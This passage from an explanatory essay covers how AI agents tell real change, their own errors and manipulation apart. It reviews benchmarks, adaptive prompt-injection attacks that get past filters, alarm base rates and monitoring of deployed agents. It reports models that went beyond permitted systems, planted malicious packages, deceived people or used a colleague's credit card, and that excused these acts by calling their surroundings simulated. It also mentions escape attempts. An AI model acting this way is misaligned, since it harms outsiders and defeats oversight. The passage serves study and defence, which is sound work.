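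Anthropic left the environments out partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly to blame for the laziness. Still, a model trained only on impossible tasks could learn to give up on everything. The original, solvable version of each task can serve as the matching case.

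Anthropic also suggests why its models mistook the real internet for a simulation. Many of their training environments are simulated, so the models may have become biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design flaws. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the rewards probably didn't encourage it. These findings are consistent with Anthropic's explanation but don't test it.

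If the hypothesis is right, this is another base-rate problem, because an agent trained almost entirely in simulations has good reason to expect another one. Making the simulations more realistic could strengthen the bias, because the agent would learn that realistic details also appear in simulations. A safer approach is to reward the agent for avoiding harm to outsiders even when it believes they are simulated. Anthropic likewise worries when a model infers that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, even if it is in one.

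## Testing whether an agent attributes surprise correctly

Matched sets of three can also test an agent, provided it hasn't trained on them. The test builder has to include all three causes, know which one produced each case, and keep the surprising observation the same within each set. The test should also score the agent's conclusion separately from its action, because an agent can leave the right account in place for the wrong reason.

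### What existing tests cover

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test whether an agent can distinguish between real change, its own error and manipulation.

CONFLICTS, a dataset of contradictory search results from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, comes closest to testing this. A model has to identify why sources disagree, with separate labels for outdated information and misinformation. But only 5 of the 458 questions involve misinformation, and there is no label for the model's own errors. *DRAGged into Conflicts* also combines its results for outdated and false sources, because the model should pick the correct answer in both cases. An agent also has to decide whom to keep trusting, since it can still trust a supplier whose form is out of date but not someone who forged one.

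In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made up for the shortage by taking 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewriting one source for each question to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation, and 3% of the unaltered ones. Jev 1.13, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text, caught 67% of the altered sets but raised false alarms on 18% of the unaltered ones. Models of this type often gave misinformation a noticeably higher probability after the change, even when they still ranked another label first. A test should therefore record the agent's probabilities as well as its first choice. The sources in the unaltered sets agreed, so these false alarm rates don't show how often a model mistakes a real change for a falsehood.

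*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 agent tasks. In some, the user states something false, for instance that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for the import tariff. In others, a customer's email address matches the company's records but the name doesn't, or a contact's details are out of date. Gemini 3 Flash handled 80% of the tasks with outdated contacts but only 7% of those with a false premise. MiniMax-M3 did best on false premises, with 68%, but handled 38% of the identity mismatches. A model's score on one kind of contradiction therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on the others. The tasks don't require the agent to identify the cause of a conflict. The scores also don't show how often an agent would object without reason, because every task contains a conflict.

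Other tests leave out at least one cause of surprise. Chao and colleagues' STALE scenarios contain only real changes. SycoBench-600, which *Wavering Oracles* (2026) extends, compares how models respond to misleading pressure and to correct suggestions, but the facts don't change. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested an agent's memory on outdated facts and planted facts separately, so the agent never had to tell one from the other.

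Singh also found that an ordinary memory test may not require attribution. On part of LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, always keeping the newest statement worked as well as carefully weighing the evidence, because the conversations rarely contained unreliable contradictions. On a test built around contradictions and outdated facts, carefully weighing the evidence scored 100, while keeping the newest statement scored 67.

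### Clues that give away the answer

An agent can pass a test without checking anything if the wording reveals the cause. Yadav found this problem in an earlier test that labeled old facts "[OUTDATED]". According to the main text of the June 2026 paper on MemStrata, removing the label cut the accuracy of the simpler methods used for comparison by up to 14 percentage points, but the appendix gives 14 points for one of these methods and 18 for another. MemStrata lost 4 points.

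Yadav's later tests therefore exclude such clues. The old and new versions of a fact differ only in the value that changed, and an automated check rejects any case that contains words such as "old", "current" or "deprecated". Only the order of arrival shows which version is newer.

Banning words doesn't remove every clue. In Yadav's cases about software versions, the model could guess that the higher version number was the newer one. When ordinary retrieval had to answer, it gave the outdated value in only 15% of these cases, compared with 35% to 40% of those about function names, settings and web addresses. Yadav ran all these tests on one small model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

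Removing every date from the pages made no significant difference to the accuracy of any model Khatri and colleagues tested. They had expected models to use publication dates to recognize outdated pages, but they suspect that the models relied on conflicting values and on phrases such as "former" and "as of", which a forger can also write.

The software around a test can also reveal the answer. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) warns against tools that write the hidden label into a field the agent can read. A file name like "forged_invoice_17" would also reveal it. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched their prompts, tool descriptions and error messages for the answers, and 54 of 1,250 candidate tasks failed the check.

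Test builders can check for leaks by training a simple classifier to predict the cause from the surprising observations alone. If the three causes are equally common and nothing leaks, the classifier should be right about a third of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the observations contain clues to the cause. Test builders can also keep the document fixed and vary only the date in the question, as Ahmed and colleagues did. They should vary the order of the documents too, because shuffling them changed between 5% and 42% of the labels from the models that return probabilities.

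Matched cases are harder than ordinary work in one respect, because many real forgeries are clumsy. An agent should use that clumsiness as evidence, and a separate set of real scam messages can measure whether it does.

### Scoring the conclusion and the action

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) separately scored whether an agent recognized a conflict while it worked, whether it then tried to resolve it, and whether it admitted any remaining doubt when its final answer was wrong. Some highly accurate agents recognized conflicts but didn't mention them in their wrong answers. An instruction in the system prompt often made agents admit more doubt, but it also lowered their accuracy.

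The score for recognizing conflicts is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of reported conflicts that were real and R is the share of real conflicts that the agent reported. Sun and colleagues included cases without a conflict so that the score would penalize agents that always report one as well as agents that never do. The two penalties are far from equal. If half the cases contain a conflict, an agent that always reports one scores 0.67, while an agent that never does scores 0. A test should therefore list false alarms separately.

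Judging recognition from an agent's reasoning is also difficult. Human reviewers agreed with one another on only 76% of these judgments. Asking the agent for its three probabilities is simpler, but the question may make it suspicious, so the tester should ask only after the agent has acted, and should ask about ordinary cases too.

Wrong diagnosis may be the main reason agents fail. Tian and colleagues gave agents tools with faults the agents could work around, such as timeouts or renamed fields in the output. None of the faults were attacks. After a failure, giving the agents a short description of the problem raised five models' success rates by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points. Giving them ten more rounds without the description raised the rates by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. The descriptions may also have hinted at the remedy, so part of the gain may not come from better diagnosis.

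A test should also require the agent to find the evidence itself. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules of the environment change without notice. Six of seven models did better when they were given the evidence than when they had to look for it, four of them by more than 15 points. An agent that attributes surprises well when given the evidence may do much worse when it has to decide where to look.

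### From test scores to real alarms

Suppose an agent takes a test with 100 cases of each cause. A confusion matrix compares the true causes with the agent's conclusions. The numbers in this one are invented.

| True cause | Agent concludes real change | Agent concludes own error | Agent concludes manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change (100) | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Own error (100) | 16 | 80 | 4 |
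| Manipulation (100) | 6 | 4 | 90 |

The agent raises an alarm whenever it concludes that manipulation has occurred. It raises 99 alarms on the test, and 90 of them (91%) are correct.

In real use, the causes aren't equally common. Suppose that of the next 1,000 surprises, 800 are real changes, 150 are the agent's own errors and 50 are attacks, and that the agent misattributes each kind at the same rate as before.

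| True cause | Agent concludes real change | Agent concludes own error | Agent concludes manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change (800) | 680 | 80 | 40 |
| Own error (150) | 24 | 120 | 6 |
| Manipulation (50) | 3 | 2 | 45 |

The agent now raises 91 alarms, and 46 of them are false. It is no worse at recognizing attacks, but real changes are 16 times as common as attacks, so mistaking even 5% of them for attacks produces 40 false alarms.

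Overall accuracy does not show this, because it is nearly the same on the test (85%) and at work (84.5%). An agent that always concluded "real change" would be right 80% of the time at work but would miss every attack.

Whether 46 false alarms are too many depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it phones the supplier at $20 a call, the 91 calls cost $1,820 and can stop 45 frauds. If it reports the sender to the police, it accuses an innocent party 46 times.

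To make the alarms more reliable, the developer should reduce the agent's false alarms on real changes. Halving them would raise the share of correct alarms from 49% to 63%, while catching all 50 attacks would raise it only to 52%.

A test with 100 real changes is also too small to predict the share of alarms that will be correct. If the agent raises 5 false alarms on them, its long-run rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11.3% (a 95% confidence interval). At work, that would mean 13 to 90 false alarms on real changes, and between 32% and 70% of all alarms would be correct. With 1,000 real changes in the test and the same 5% rate, that last range would narrow to between 44% and 55%.

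### Attackers who adapt

The 90% detection rate holds only for attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can watch how an agent responds and revise the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this by having a language model rewrite prompt injections. PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% got through once AutoDojo adapted them. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, only the policy checker Progent remained effective against the adapted ones.

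*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a larger gap. Some defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. But the paper tested fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

Recent models still have this problem. According to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped being a challenge by mid-2025, and by fall 2026 human attackers were perhaps succeeding less and less too. The Google DeepMind team then built a more capable automated attacker, which reliably got models to follow instructions planted in tool output, including models that public tests had rated as robust. The planted instructions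 asked for random harmless actions, so a model couldn't pass just by recognizing that an action was dangerous.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, tested several defended models with the attack tool PISmith. In most cases PISmith never found a successful attack to learn from, and the paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness. Adapting an attack can also be counterproductive. *AgentCanary* (2026), which scores safe outcomes and awareness of the attack separately, found cases in which revised attacks made models more cautious.

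These studies tested planted instructions. In a test of attribution, the attacker should also be able to revise forged updates after seeing whether the agent believed them, but shouldn't control the supplier's phone or the operator's records. Every round should include genuine notices, or an agent could succeed by rejecting everything. If such an attacker cut the detection rate in the example from 90% to 60%, the agent would miss 20 attacks instead of 5, and 61% of its alarms would be false.

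### When "this is staged" is the right answer

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise to see whether newer models would behave the same way. A model could get the flag only by going beyond the permitted systems, and an auditor model ran the simulated internet. In 82% of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

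In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 regarded everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people it encountered for bots or actors. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did. The whole scene was a simulation, so a model that said so was right. The result therefore has two possible explanations, with very different implications for safety. The models may cause harm only when they correctly recognize a simulation, or they may convince themselves they are in one whenever that suits the task, as Mythos 5 apparently did on the real internet.

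Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear permissions. The auditor's messages may also read as if a language model wrote them, which would justify a model's suspicion. Anthropic also doesn't trust the exact ranking of the models. In a separate test of whether models would try to escape from a restricted environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%, although it had caused severe harm in only 27% of the runs in the security exercise.

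Replaying transcripts of the real incidents avoids part of the problem, because the recorded tool outputs came from the real internet and the right answer is that the systems are real. Anthropic stopped two of these transcripts at key points and asked various models about the systems. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time in one transcript and 79% in the other, while Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so at most 22% of the time. The models' next actions depended heavily on the transcript. Opus 5 always declined to continue Mythos 5's attack but almost never declined to continue the research model's. A weakness of replays is that the model has to continue from another model's decisions.

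Testers could also mix staged cases with real, low-risk ones and check whether the agent's suspicion is calibrated. As in training, harming apparent outsiders should count against the agent even when it correctly believes they are simulated.

### Checking an agent that is already at work

A deployed agent faces real surprises whose causes nobody knows in advance. The operator can still check the agent's conclusions about those causes in several ways.

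| Check | When the result arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the later outcome | Days or months later | Whether the attribution was right | Mistakes that nobody reports |
| Rereading in a fresh context | Within minutes, possibly before the agent acts | Biased or careless reading of the evidence | False beliefs that both copies of the model share |
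| Audit of memory changes | At any time, if the log is complete | Claims that became facts without support | False claims with proper-looking support |

Later outcomes are the best standard for judging whether an agent attributed a surprise correctly. For example, an unpaid supplier will eventually complain, which can show that a payment went to a forger. The operator has to save the probabilities the agent gave each explanation at the time of the surprise, then score them once the truth is known.

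Some mistakes may stay hidden for a long time, so the operator should also investigate a random sample of cases in which the agent saw no attack. This is slow when attacks are rare. In the example, 5 missed attacks are hidden among 909 surprises that raised no alarm, and phoning a random 100 of those suppliers would have only a 44% chance of finding even one. The operator can learn more quickly by adding its own forged notices to the agent's ordinary mail and blocking payments to the forged accounts. It then knows which notices are forged, and can test the agent in otherwise real conditions.

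Having a new copy of the model do the rereading, as in Anthropic's comparison of isolated outputs with the original runs, is much faster. But leaving out the agent's reasoning doesn't always help. Without it, Anthropic's monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's harmful actions but flagged nothing in the research model's run, probably because the tool outputs alone didn't make the harm clear. When it could see the reasoning, the monitor caught that incident, but only because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had caused. The operator should run the check both with and without the reasoning and look into any disagreement.

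Memory audits matter because one false entry can affect many later decisions. For each change, the auditor should check what the agent stored, which source supported it and whether the agent ran the checks it recorded. *MemSecBench* (2026) lists typical failures, including treating expired information as current and letting untrusted memories override better sources. It also counts repairs that delete sound memories along with malicious ones, so an audit should check what a clean-up removed.

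The agent's own notes aren't enough for this. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied attackers who insert false records of completed safety steps into those notes. Their defence keeps a separate log that only the agent's trusted software can write to, and lets the agent skip a step only if the log shows it was completed. In tests with three models and three scenarios, the defence stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate work. A rival defence, SENTINEL, blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations.

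Such a log could show that the agent phoned the supplier before it changed the account, but not that the person who answered told the truth. The operator would still have to compare the new account with later outcomes.
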